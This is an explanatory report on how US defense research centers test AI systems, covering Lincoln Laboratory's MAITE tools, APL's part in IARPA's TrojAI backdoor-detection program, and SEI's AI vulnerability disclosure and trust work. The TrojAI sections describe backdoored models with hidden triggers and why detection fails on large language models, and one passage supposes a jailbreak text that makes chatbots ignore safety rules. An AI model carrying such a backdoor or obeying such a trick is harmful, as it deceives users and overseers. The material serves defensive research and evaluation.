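Any federal agency may ask the laboratory for research within the contract's general scope, and the laboratory chooses which requests to accept. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DoW Project Sponsor Guide* (2026) explains how a project starts. The agency and the laboratory agree directly on the technical plan, under a sponsoring agreement that promises both "maximum technical freedom." An Air Force office then puts the project on contract. If the project is classified, the technical summary sent to that office may contain only a project number and the word "Classified." The laboratory could therefore test a secret AI system for years without the public learning of the project.

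### A shared toolbox for the Defense Department

Military programs that wanted to test an AI model have often written their own software to do it. *CDAO JATIC*, by Kitware, a company that supplies some of the newer tools, called the result "quite fragmented," with few guarantees that one program's tools would work with another's. In November 2022 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) asked industry for prototypes to fix this (Bennet, *DoD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation*, 2022). The effort is called the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, or JATIC.

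CDAO's 2024 slide deck *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* lists the problems the office hoped to solve. Many military testers knew little about AI, tools were hard to move between networks and missions, and few tools could imitate realistic operating conditions. CDAO wanted its guidance and tools to get testers without AI expertise to "an ~80-90% solution."

CDAO's four levels of testing resemble MITRE's, running from the model alone up to realistic missions against realistic adversaries. CDAO limited JATIC to the first level because many programs can share tools for testing models, while the later levels require detailed knowledge of each mission. The program started with image classification (deciding what a picture shows) and object detection (also locating each object). For the launcher-finding software in the opening example, JATIC's tools could measure how well the model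 finds launchers in stored pictures, but not whether analysts rely on the software too much.

IBM supplied a library of attacks on AI models, Kitware supplied software that highlights the parts of a picture that influenced a model's prediction, and MORSE Corp supplied a tool that checks test data for wrong labels. CDAO credited two more tools to "MIT." One, the rAI Toolbox, alters pictures to test a model's robustness to changed conditions. The other was the "jatic toolbox," which MIT Lincoln Laboratory renamed MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering) in December 2023.

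### How the common interfaces work

MAITE deals with a dull but expensive problem. A tester may have a model from one company, pictures from another and a scoring program from a university, each of which stores its data differently. Someone then has to write code to translate between them, and that code is often fragile and poorly documented. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *MAITE's Vision for Interoperability in AI Test and Evaluation* sets out standard interfaces for five kinds of component:

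- a *dataset*, which supplies each picture with its correct answer and notes about it;
- a *data loader*, which supplies the same material in batches;
- an *augmentation*, which alters a batch, for instance by blurring the pictures;
- a *model*, which takes pictures and returns predictions;
- a *metric*, which compares the predictions with the correct answers.

If every developer follows the interfaces, a tester can replace one model with another without changing the rest of the test. A type checker, which examines code before it runs, can confirm that a model's output has the expected type, but not that the numbers in it mean what the test assumes. For example, MAITE expects an object detector to describe each box with four numbers that give the positions of two opposite corners. A model that gave one corner, a width and a height would also return four numbers, so it could pass the type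 check and then score very badly even though its boxes were in the right place.

MAITE also does not specify how to assemble and record a complete test. The laboratory wants tests to be easy to reproduce for later audits, but it acknowledged that there was not yet a standard for building the full test sequence, and therefore no central way to keep records. Two offices could use the same components and still be unable to reconstruct each other's results.

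The interfaces have some use outside the laboratory. XAITK's *JATIC* page describes two attempts to adapt XAITK's picture-highlighting software to MAITE, one by replacing the software's own interface and the other by adding a translation layer. MAITE went from version 0.1.0 in May 2023 to 0.9.0 in September 2025.

### Measuring the damage from blur and noise

Suppose the intelligence office has 500 satellite pictures that show 400 missile launchers in total. It wants to know how well the detector works on pictures with blur, which haze or a shaking camera can cause, and with noise, the random speckle that a sensor adds in poor light. The numbers in this example are invented.

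The testers first decide what counts as finding a launcher. A common rule compares the predicted box with the correct one and divides the area they share by the total area they cover. A score of at least 0.5 is a hit. If both boxes measure 20 by 20 pixels and the prediction is 5 pixels too far to the right, they share 15 × 20 = 300 square pixels and cover 400 + 400 − 300 = 500. The score is 0.6, which is a hit. If the prediction is 8 pixels too far, the score falls to 240/560, or 0.43, and the launcher counts as missed. The rule matters here because blur may shift the predicted box even when the model can still detect the launcher.

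Next, the testers put the pictures, the detector and the scoring rule into MAITE's format. They write one augmentation for blur and another for noise, each with three strengths. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Overview of MAITE Protocols* (2025), an augmentation can record its changes in each picture's notes, so the testers can later trace a failure to a particular setting. They then run MAITE's "evaluate" function once on the clean pictures and once on each altered set, keeping everything else the same.

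| Strength | Launchers found, blur | False boxes, blur | Launchers found, noise | False boxes, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 380 (95%) | 40 | 380 (95%) | 40 |
| 1 | 372 (93%) | 42 | 360 (90%) | 70 |
| 2 | 340 (85%) | 50 | 312 (78%) | 130 |
| 3 | 248 (62%) | 62 | 260 (65%) | 240 |

*Illustrative numbers, not results from a real system.*

Slight blur barely affects the detector, but its performance drops sharply between strengths 2 and 3. An average over the four rows, about 84%, would hide that drop. At strength 3, blur and noise look equally bad if the office counts only the launchers found. But noise also produces 240 false boxes, so nearly half of the detector's marks are wrong, compared with a fifth under blur. The office might therefore send very noisy pictures straight to a human analyst.

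To predict the detector's performance from the table, the office must know how often real pictures are this blurred. If 10% of them have strength-3 blur and the rest are clean, the detector should find about 92% of launchers. In a hazier region where 40% are that blurred, it should find about 82%. Those percentages of blurred pictures have to come from people who know the satellite and the weather, because MAITE can't supply them. Blur added by a formula may also differ from real haze, so good testers would check some results against pictures taken in bad conditions.

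### Can people check a system by reading its rules?

Engineers can test a detector by comparing its output with correct answers. A robot that plans its own route may have thousands of acceptable routes, so engineers sometimes write rules that every plan must follow and ask people to check the rules instead. These rules make up a formal specification, written in a logical language with exact meanings. Researchers have often described such specifications as easy for humans to interpret. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reports a test of that claim at Lincoln Laboratory.

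The experiment used signal temporal logic, which can express rules such as "always stay away from red between steps 0 and 20" or "eventually reach the flag." Participants considered a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which the blue team had to pick up a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red players, who did not move. They saw a starting position and a specification, then decided whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win. For example, a specification that required blue to reach the flag safely but not to bring it home would be invalid, since blue could obey it and still not win.

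The 62 participants included members of the public and people recruited from research groups in formal methods, the field that develops these languages. Thirteen rated themselves as familiar with the field. After practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 cases from a set of 60, with extra pay for correct answers. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed blue to lose. The cases showed the specification as a raw formula, an English translation or a decision tree.

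Participants got an average of 13.6 out of 30 right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing randomly among the three answers would get 10 right on average. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so a person who approved every one without reading it would average 15, more than the participants did.

The errors also leaned in a dangerous direction, because participants usually judged valid specifications correctly but usually misjudged those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggested that people may have stopped once they found a winning plan, without looking for a losing one. Participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The English translation did not significantly improve accuracy, although participants tended to prefer it.

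This is a serious problem for assurance that ends with an expert reading the rules and signing a form. Software can prove that a robot obeys its specification, but people still have to notice when the specification is wrong, and these reviewers were worst at that. An agency would do better to ask reviewers to find a plan that obeys the rules but still fails, and to score them on whether they catch flaws it planted. Siu and colleagues proposed related changes, such as showing example plans alongside the rules and borrowing training methods from auditing.

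The experiment does not give an error rate for military reviewers, because the task was new to everyone, a mistake cost participants less than a dollar in lost pay, and even the experts had little practice at this kind of checking. The experiment also dates from 2023, and newer AI tools could search for losing plans and show them to the reviewer. That might help more than a translation did, but it would have to be tested separately with people.

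### Language models, agents and systems in service

MAITE's 2025 overview defines data formats for image classification and object detection. Its basic design suits language models less well, because its metrics compare each prediction with a correct answer, and a question that calls for a long written answer rarely has just one. The design is even harder to apply to AI agents, because each action an agent takes changes the situation it faces next. CDAO's 2024 slides advised testers that generative AI made it even more important to evaluate the human and the AI together, but JATIC's scope does not include that kind of evaluation.

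The laboratory's public statements from 2025 and 2026 mainly describe plans. In its annual report, the laboratory said it would work with the Defense Department and the intelligence community on assessing and improving the security and reliability of AI systems, but it gave no methods or test scores. The agenda for MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *7th RAAINS Workshop* (2026), held in March, listed a track on "Trusted and Assured AI" with a session at the Top Secret level. Another session covered "multi-agent systems," but its listed talks were about robots, swarms and sensors.

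For JATIC and MAITE, the public record shows working tools but no results on a fielded military system. CDAO published general lessons from AI programs it had helped test, including a warning that a program's first choice of metrics will be wrong, but it didn't name the programs or say how their systems performed.

The closest thing to a real test in the laboratory's annual report is its account of NorthPole, an IBM processor for running AI models. The laboratory flew the chip on an aircraft over Joint Base Cape Cod, where it "accurately detected test vehicles on the ground" and used much less power than other commercial AI processors. The account includes no detection rate, false-alarm count or description of the weather, and the laboratory was still working with military users to validate the technology.

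Lincoln Laboratory used machine learning and other methods to develop ACAS Xr, a collision-avoidance system for helicopters. Based on their own analysis, the laboratory's researchers predict that the system will cut the risk of a midair collision by more than 95%. The laboratory did not expect to finalize the system until 2026.

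## Johns Hopkins APL and the detection of hidden backdoors in AI models

APL helped run TrojAI, a program for the US intelligence agencies that set out to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that someone has deliberately built into an AI model. The program published its scores, its methods and thousands of the models it used, whereas Lincoln Laboratory has published tools for testing AI but almost no results.

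### The largest university-affiliated center

APL dates from 1942, according to the Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)*, and the Navy is its primary sponsor. In August 2022 the Navy awarded the laboratory a new contract without competition. GovConWire valued it at $4.4 billion over five years, or $10.6 billion over ten if the Navy uses every option. According to HigherGov, the government had committed about $3.87 billion under the contract by mid-2026. The contract pays APL's costs plus a fixed fee, whereas MIT earns no fee for running Lincoln Laboratory.

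The award notice, reprinted in Defense Daily's *Contract Award*, lists the fields in which APL may work, such as submarine security, guided missiles and space science. The list does not name AI, though AI would fit under "information technology, simulation, modeling, and operations analysis." Defense Daily reports that a second contract, worth $1.75 billion and due to end in October 2029, covers classified and unclassified research for the Pentagon's research and engineering office.

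APL receives more federal research money than the other 14 UARCs combined. In fiscal year 2024, agencies committed $1.29 billion to it, or 59% of the UARC total, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal obligations to University Affiliated Research Centers for research and experimental development*. The next largest, Utah State University's Space Dynamics Laboratory, got $213 million. A year earlier, APL received 67% of a smaller total, according to the same series.

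The Defense Department supplied 64% of APL's 2024 funding and NASA 33%, so APL depends less on defense than Lincoln Laboratory does. The figures have no separate column for the intelligence agencies, and they don't show how much APL received for TrojAI.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, paid for TrojAI. IARPA's *TrojAI* page gives the example of a model that sorts people into soldiers and civilians by their clothing. Someone has tampered with the model so that it treats anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The patch is the *trigger*, and the model works properly without it.

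A normal accuracy test therefore won't expose the problem. If nobody thought to include a certain painted mark in the office's test pictures, the launcher-finding software in the opening example could find 95% of the launchers in those pictures and still miss every launcher that carried the mark.

Agencies often buy a finished model, or adapt one that a stranger posted online, without seeing how it was trained. IARPA therefore wanted software that could inspect a finished model and estimate the chance that it contained a backdoor. Backdoors are hard to detect partly because clean models also make strange mistakes. For example, a model that has seen cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Such flaws, which the test teams call "natural" trojans in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), caused false alarms throughout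 the program.

### How the sealed tests worked

IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019 and work began in 2020. Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International led the teams that built detectors. APL, NIST, Carnegie Mellon's SEI and Sandia National Laboratories handled testing. The program ran as a series of rounds, each on one kind of AI model:

1. The testers trained a large set of models, about half of them with backdoors. They tried to make all of them accurate, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by spotting badly trained models.
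2. They divided the models into a training set, a test set and a holdout set, and published only the training set.
3. Each team used the training set to develop a detector, then packed the program and everything it needed into a single file called a container.
4. NIST ran the container on the test set, using machines with no network connection. For each model, the detector returned a probability that it contained a backdoor.
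5. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Teams could revise their detectors and try again roughly every 12 hours.

The testers produced 19,264 models this way. The first image round, in June 2020, had 1,000 models for training, 100 for testing and 100 in the holdout set.

The holdout set was needed because teams could make repeated attempts, and a team that keeps adjusting its detector and watching its score can gradually fit it to the test set without ever seeing the models. After the first round, NIST also ran detectors on the holdout models, and several still met the success mark, according to *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020). A later check on a 2021 image round found that some detectors had overfitted to the published models, performing much better on them than on the withheld ones. Those detectors did no better on the test set than on the holdout set, so they had not overfitted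 to the test set.

NIST decided against sending the test models to the teams and asking for answers. That would have been much simpler, but people might have worked out some of the answers by hand, and IARPA wanted detectors that work without human help.

### What APL did

*Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) described TrojAI as a collaboration between NIST, IARPA and APL. IARPA set the goals and funded the program, and NIST ran the servers and the leaderboard. APL's part is harder to isolate because the final report credits much of the testing to the partners jointly. Twelve researchers from APL and eleven from NIST are listed as authors of that report.

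APL's analysis of the detectors' scores is the clearest example of its own work. At first the program ranked detectors by cross-entropy, a measure that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A detector that gives a clean model a 99.9% chance of having a backdoor gets a penalty of 6.9, while one that says 90% gets 2.3, though both made the same mistake. APL built a dashboard to compare this measure with others and found that some teams were working hard to reduce the penalty instead of finding more backdoors.

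In a round on models that detect malicious PDF files, one team restricted its detector to two outputs, 0 and 0.92, and achieved the round's best cross-entropy, 0.147. Another entry from the same team was better at telling clean models from tampered ones but had a worse cross-entropy, 0.244. Cross-entropy was the official score, so an agency choosing by it would have passed over the second detector.

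Partly because of APL's findings, the program added a measure called AUC, which later became its main measure. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen tampered model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

APL also looked for what made a backdoor easier to find. In one image round, detectors did better on models with two triggers than on models with one. A similar analysis for object detection was inconclusive.

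### Results by type of model

The table shows strong entries from four rounds, though not always the best one.

| Type of model | Round | AUC | Models in test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | August 2022 | 0.938 | 144 |
| Image classification | September 2022 | 0.966 | 216 |
| PDF malware detection | December 2022 | 0.992 | 120 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.0 (four teams) | 12 |

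Each of these impressive scores came from a detector that a team had tuned for that round. Moving from images to text took the teams a lot of extra work. Even among the early image rounds, many detectors that did well on one set of models did poorly on the next, although one team's later entries carried over better. The test sets also covered very few of the models a detector might have to check. The testers calculated that the settings they could vary in one 2021 image round allowed about 900 million different models, and they had analyzed around 300 of them.

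Reese and colleagues combined the best detector from each team, and the combination had a lower (better) cross-entropy than the best single detector in 10 of the first 11 rounds. An agency would probably do better combining detectors from several suppliers than using the winner alone.

An agency that screened models for backdoors would still have to expect many false alarms. About half of TrojAI's models were tampered with. Nobody knows how common backdoors are among the models that agencies buy, but they are probably much rarer, so a larger share of the models it flagged would be clean.

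### What failed to carry over to large language models

The perfect scores in the last row of the table are the least reliable because the test set had only 12 models. The tampered models also tended to complete their own trigger phrases, which made them unusually easy to detect.

SEI researchers then tried the four perfect detectors on 12 large language models with weaker backdoors, whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. By contrast, in a similar earlier test on smaller language models that answer questions about a text, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

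Both main detection methods become harder to use as the model or the number of possible inputs grows. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in the numbers a model has learned, but in a model with billions of numbers, the traces of tampering can be too faint to detect. *Trigger inversion* works backward to find an input that sets off the hidden behavior. With images, software can change the pixels a little at a time and track the model's response, but words can't be adjusted as gradually, and there are too many possible prompts to try them all.

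Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and traditional detection methods obsolete. Their program, TrojAI, had four perfect scores, but SEI's results support this assessment. The largest models in TrojAI had 9 billion parameters, and the program did not cover reasoning models or AI agents, so its scores are poor evidence about the frontier models that agencies want to use in 2026.

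Removing a backdoor proved harder than finding one. The program scored each repair by multiplying the fraction of the backdoor's success it removed by the fraction of the model's normal accuracy it kept. For example, if a repair cuts a trigger's success rate from 90% to 30% and lowers the model's accuracy from 80% to 72%, it has removed two thirds of the backdoor's success and kept nine tenths of the accuracy, for a score of 0.6.

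In the October 2024 round on language models, the best score on the leaderboard reproduced in the final report was 0.52. An entry listed under the name of NIST's sample code scored 0.45, so the best team had improved on it only slightly. The scoring formula is also lenient, because it counts a clean model as fully repaired whatever the software does to its backdoor score. Reese and colleagues concluded that complete removal remains unsolved. An agency that finds a backdoor should probably replace the model if it can.

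### What made the openness possible

An intelligence agency funded TrojAI, and two defense research centers and a nuclear weapons laboratory helped test the results. Yet anyone can download most of the models and read the scores, because the testers made their own models instead of borrowing ones that agencies use. They started from research datasets of street scenes, Android apps and network traffic, and later from publicly available language models, so they needed no classified pictures or vendor's secret weights.

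The remaining secrecy was mostly temporary. The test models had to stay hidden while teams were competing, but after the first round NIST arranged to release both the test set and the holdout set. It later published thousands of leftover models, though NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2025) warns that some might be badly trained. A list of failures in a model built for a contest is useful mainly to researchers, unlike a list of the launchers that a real system misses, which would help an enemy.

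IARPA also wanted outsiders to take part from the beginning. Kristopher Reese, the program manager, told AFCEA, a defense communications and electronics association, that the teams had produced just over 150 publications. He and his colleagues acknowledged in the final report that they had hoped to involve the wider research community more than they did.

This openness made the program's tests less realistic. The published scores are for models built for the program, so readers can't tell from them whether any agency has found a backdoor in a system it uses. Because the containers run without a network connection, an agency could copy one onto a classified system and check its own model there, without showing the model to the team that wrote the detector. Users also had to be able to retrain official entries on a new set of similar models. The results of any such checks would probably be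 classified.

### The institute APL shares with its university

The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy depends on APL's tie to a university, unlike TrojAI. The university committed $30 million to the institute in 2020, according to Johns Hopkins APL. APL and the university's Whiting School of Engineering jointly run the institute, which studies how to make self-driving cars, drones and other autonomous systems safe and trustworthy. In *The Johns Hopkins Institute for Assured Autonomy*, LaPointe, Dahbura and colleagues (2021) divided the institute's work into technology, the way autonomous systems interact with people and each other, and policy.

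Ten projects were listed for 2020 to 2022, each led by at least one researcher from APL and one from elsewhere in Johns Hopkins. One project developed tests to show whether a software update had introduced new failures into an autonomous system. Another was aimed at protecting image-recognition software from patches that an attacker sticks on real objects. Aurora Schmidt of APL, who co-led a project on verifying systems that keep learning, also co-wrote the TrojAI report.

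The institute's director, James Bellingham, has simultaneously been a research professor on campus and a senior adviser at APL, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *IAA Executive Director Bellingham Joins Johns Hopkins as Bloomberg Distinguished Professor*. He was still director in December 2025, when he spoke at the Johns Hopkins University workshop *Humans in an Autonomous and Robotic World*.

The arrangement probably helps APL, which does mostly defense work, in two ways. Its staff can work with professors and students who have no part in its classified projects, and the university's money can pay for research that no sponsor has requested. MIT keeps a greater distance from Lincoln Laboratory. But LaPointe and colleagues wrote when most of the institute's projects were new, and they reported no results, so their article can't show whether the institute has improved APL's testing for agencies.

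### Learning to build language models in order to judge them

In April 2026, Johns Hopkins APL announced that it had trained two language models from scratch, with one billion and two billion parameters. Samuel Barham, who led the work, said the government needs a trusted adviser to vet the models it uses and evaluate its adversaries' models. APL paid for the project with its own funds. One of Barham's two named collaborators, Ted Staley, had also worked on TrojAI.

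Barham said the larger model performed about as well as commercial models of similar size trained with similar resources. The team also wrote software to predict and prevent the sudden failures that can ruin a training run, and released its code for feeding large collections of text to a model. APL says it can now train models with up to tens of billions of parameters.

This experience should make APL a better tester. People who have trained a model know where its weaknesses may come from, and they can build models with known faults to check whether a test finds them, as the TrojAI teams did. But the announcement is about building models and includes no evaluation of a frontier model or an AI agent. Two billion parameters is also small, even compared with the largest models in TrojAI.

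APL is already using the code to develop language models for government work, including defense against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. If an agency asks APL to compare one of these models with a company's model, it will be judging its own product. The agency could avoid this by giving the comparison to another center, or by having NIST run both models on sealed test data, as NIST did for the TrojAI detectors.

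## AI security and trust measurement at the Software Engineering Institute

SEI, which helped test the TrojAI detectors, worked on flaws in ordinary software for decades before turning to AI. Carnegie Mellon University has run the institute for the Defense Department since 1985, and in 2025 the department renewed the contract for five years. According to the university's *Renewed Mission*, SEI is the only FFRDC that focuses on software engineering, AI and cybersecurity.

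SEI's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) dates from 1988, the year of the Morris worm, an early program that spread itself across the internet. The center mediates between people who find software flaws and the companies that have to fix them. Publishing a flaw immediately gives attackers a head start, but a company may ignore a private warning. Under *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, the finder reports the flaw privately, the company gets time to prepare a fix, and the public learns about it afterwards. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* summarizes the process as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is "no one."

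The Defense Department funded the 2017 edition of the guide, by Householder, Wassermann and colleagues. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, sponsors CERT/CC's public database of flaws.

### From a private report to a public notice

In August 2023, SEI started an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) to do similar work for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, the team concentrates on AI systems that defense and national security organizations use. It covers ordinary software bugs in AI products, weaknesses that let an attacker fool a model, and attacks that combine the two. The team includes network engineers, machine-learning practitioners and people who study attackers. SEI said when it founded AISIRT that the team would also draw on experts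 from across the university.

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI system can report it through VINCE, CERT/CC's online platform for handling such cases. A newer option is FLARE-AI, an open-source form that can send one report to several organizations. Two SEI employees helped design it. The paper *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems. CERT/CC's form had up to 29 fields, 13 of them required, while FLARE-AI requires six. CERT/CC was one of three organizations in the survey that let people report anonymously.

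Staff from CERT/CC and AISIRT then review the report, which can be slow. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, and Gregory Touhill, director of SEI's CERT division, told a security conference in 2024 that the complexity of AI systems made problems harder to sort and diagnose. They also said the tools for finding AI flaws weren't good enough yet.

If the staff confirm the report, they contact the developer and look for other companies with the same problem. An outside coordinator is probably most useful at this stage, since dozens of products may use the same model or software. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, McIlvenny pointed out that people who report a flaw in one system don't usually check other companies' systems for it. Longpre and colleagues found that companies don't routinely pass the reports they receive on to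 competitors.

Finally, CERT/CC can publish a vulnerability note and give the flaw a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the standard list that lets everyone refer to a flaw by the same name.

### A flaw in a widely used AI library

On September 1, 2026, CERT/CC published *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk*, a note about Hugging Face's software library for building and running AI models. Some models come with extra code written by whoever uploaded them. That code could be malicious, so the library is supposed to get the user's consent before fetching it. According to the note, one part of the library fetched and saved the code before checking for consent, so the code ended up on the user's computer even if they refused.

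CERT/CC had reserved a CVE number on August 25, a week before publication, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-80047* (2026). OSV's *CVE-2026-80047* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, rates the severity 7.8 out of 10, or high. By September 24, CERT/CC had added links from Hugging Face to a code change and version 5.17.0 of the library.

CERT/CC also had to correct the note, which first listed versions 4.49.0 through 5.8.1 as vulnerable and later listed 4.57.0 through 5.16.1. A company using a version released between 5.8.1 and 5.16.1 could have wrongly concluded from the first note that it was safe. Users therefore need to recheck a notice after it comes out, especially in the first few weeks.

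CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Notes Database* now includes AI flaws alongside flaws in other products. One page lists 15 notes dated August 7 to September 16, 2026. Three concern AI software, and the others include notes on a pair of wireless earbuds and an online video game. One of the 15 retracts an earlier note about a home router.

These notes are public because the products they cover are public. AISIRT also covers systems inside defense and intelligence organizations, and a flaw in one of those systems could stay secret for as long as the system is in use.

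### Where AI flaws fit the software process badly

The Transformers flaw suited CERT/CC's process well because it was in a known piece of code, it affected certain versions, and one company could release a fix. Flaws in a model's behavior often have none of these features. SEI has known about this difficulty since at least 2021, when its researchers asked in the talk *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* what would happen if flaws in machine learning got CVE numbers.

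Someone might discover a paragraph of text that makes chatbots from four companies ignore their safety rules. No single line of code is at fault. One company might retrain its model and cut the trick's success rate from 80% to 5%, though it is unclear whether that counts as a fix. The other three might take months longer. If CERT/CC publishes when the first company is ready, it exposes the other three companies' users, but if it waits for all four, the first company's customers won't know in the meantime about a trick that still works 5% of the time.

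Even identifying the product can be difficult. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model's version, how the user reached it (such as through a website or another company's app) and sometimes the user's location, because laws differ. Most of the surveyed forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open-ended box.

CERT/CC's form covers security vulnerabilities, so it is a poor place to report a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice when no attacker is involved. The FLARE-AI team argued in MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that coordinated disclosure should include safety problems like this. A coordinator would then have to decide what a model should have answered, which is much more contentious than deciding whether a consent check came too late.

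Some evidence is illegal to possess, so a researcher who finds that an image generator produces sexual images of children can't safely attach an example to the report. Of the 12 systems surveyed, only the AI Incident Database had guidance on this.

*Mind the Gap* (2024), a position paper on disclosure in AI security, raised two more problems: protecting companies' intellectual property while investigating a flaw, and getting the right organization to take responsibility for it. The paper proposed that an independent third party monitor incident reporting and advise those affected. CERT/CC already does much of this for software and would be a natural candidate.

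McIlvenny and Touhill were more optimistic about the existing process. Their first lesson from running AISIRT was that "AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities," and they wanted to adapt mature security practices instead of starting again. That seems right for cases like Transformers, but less so for the chatbot trick, where it is hard to agree on what counts as a fix. McIlvenny herself expected at least 20% of the team's structure to change. FLARE-AI should help with missing details and reaching several companies at once. Its designers describe it as a working demo, so it is too early to know how much faster flaws will get fixed.

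### Measuring trust in autonomous weapons

While AISIRT deals with systems that fail, SEI's Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) studies whether people can tell when a system is likely to fail. *Calibrated trust* means relying on a system as much as its reliability justifies. The claims staff in the MITRE example, who overlooked most of the missing records, trusted the summaries too much. An analyst who rechecks every picture by hand, even where the software is nearly always right, trusts it too little.

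An analyst can accept the launcher-finding software's marks about as often as they are correct and still not know when to trust it. Suppose the software marks 100 spots and is right about 80 of them. One analyst accepts 80 marks, of which 64 are real launchers and 16 are mistakes. That is 80% of the correct marks and 80% of the wrong ones, no better than picking at random. A second analyst accepts 78 marks, of which 76 are real, so this analyst can tell when to trust the software. Testers therefore need to record each decision along with the correct answer.

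The Pentagon's research and engineering office launched CaTE with SEI in 2023. Potomac Officers Club, a networking organization for government contractors, put the center's funding at about $20 million. Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI, wanted the center to bring the technology's testers and developers together. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* says there were no established standards for measuring calibrated trust at the time and describes CaTE as the first such hub under a nongovernmental organization.

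Some of the work took place outside SEI. Short, Cady and colleagues report in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* that an Army laboratory collected measures of trust from more than 80 soldiers during table-top exercises, mock battles, simulations and engineering trials. The mix of settings is sensible because a soldier who trusts a targeting system in a table-top exercise may behave differently under simulated fire.

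On April 11, 2025, SEI published CaTE's guidebook for lethal autonomous weapons that use machine-learning models. SEI researchers Andrew Mellinger, Tyler Brooks, Christopher Fairfax and Daniel Justice wrote it. According to SEI's library entry, quoted in *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), the guidebook gives recommendations for developing, testing, evaluating, verifying and validating these weapons. It emphasizes "system trustworthiness and operator trust," so testers have to examine the operators as well as the weapon.

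A weapon's reliability and its operators' trust in it need separate tests because good results on one can hide bad results on the other. A weapon might identify targets very reliably in trials and still be dangerous if its operators keep trusting it in fog, where it does much worse. Conversely, if a weapon picks the wrong target half the time and its operators know this, their trust is well calibrated, but nobody should field the weapon. In *Developing AI Trust*, Razin and Alexander (2024) made the related point that military testers should look beyond a system's technical qualities to how people come to trust it.

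The Pentagon's own guidance includes similar recommendations to the guidebook's. Two months earlier, the Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) had listed calibrated trust among the areas that testers should examine during development, when changes are cheaper. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) followed in September. The Pentagon cleared that guidebook for unlimited public release, so advice on how to test an autonomous weapon is much easier to find than test results.

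### The 2024 paper with OpenAI

OpenAI approached SEI in 2023 to better understand the safety of its models, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and OpenAI Recommend Ways To Evaluate Large Language Models*. Jeff Gennari, Shing-hon Lau and Sam Perl of SEI wrote the resulting paper, *Considerations for Evaluating Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Tasks*, with Joel Parish and Girish Sastry of OpenAI. Parish and Sastry contributed their experience with language models in cybersecurity and their knowledge of the relevant policies. The paper was about how to design tests and did not certify any OpenAI product.

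Neither the university's announcement nor SEI's summary of the paper mentions a payment, so it is unclear whether there was one. This would matter to an agency that wanted SEI's opinion of an OpenAI model, and it matters more since the 2026 proposal to use SEI to assess frontier models. Even without a payment, an agency would want to know that SEI had worked with OpenAI.

The paper's main criticism was that people were judging models by exam questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo had done very well on a common exam for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, but this didn't show that it could break into anything. The paper divided knowledge into three kinds, and later tests fit this division fairly well.

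| Kind of knowledge | What the model has to do | Later example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | Recall textbook facts | MITRE's multiple-choice test, TACTL |
| Practical | Solve a self-contained problem | Capture-the-flag exercises |
| Applied | Reach a broad goal in an open-ended situation | MITRE's simulated network, CyberLayer |

OODA Loop's *Two Emergent and Sophisticated Approaches to LLM Implementation in Cybersecurity* reprints SEI's summary of all 14 recommendations, which fall into four groups.

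- *Define the real task.* Testers should write down how a person does the job, be careful with existing data sets, and decide whether the model will work alone or with people.
- *Represent it properly.* A narrow subtask shouldn't stand in for the whole job. Testers also need to build systems the model can interact with, and give it the help a person would have in real life, but not the simplifications of a classroom exam.
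- *Make the test robust.* Testers should settle the grading in advance, change names and wording to see whether the score holds up, and check whether the model saw the answers in training. CERT/CC's own notes are an example of the last problem, since a model trained after September 2026 may simply remember the Transformers flaw.
- *Report the results fairly.* Finding a flaw in one function does not show that a model can find flaws in a whole web application. Testers should estimate the best and worst cases, try several current models, and make clear whether they are measuring what a model can do or how much risk it creates.

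Some of this advice quickly became easier to follow. According to the university's announcement, the tools to generate enough realistic scenarios and let a model act in them did not exist in 2024. By early 2025, MITRE was running models in CyberLayer. Irregular later built CyScenarioBench around whole scenarios because isolated tasks do not test how each step of an attack depends on the others.

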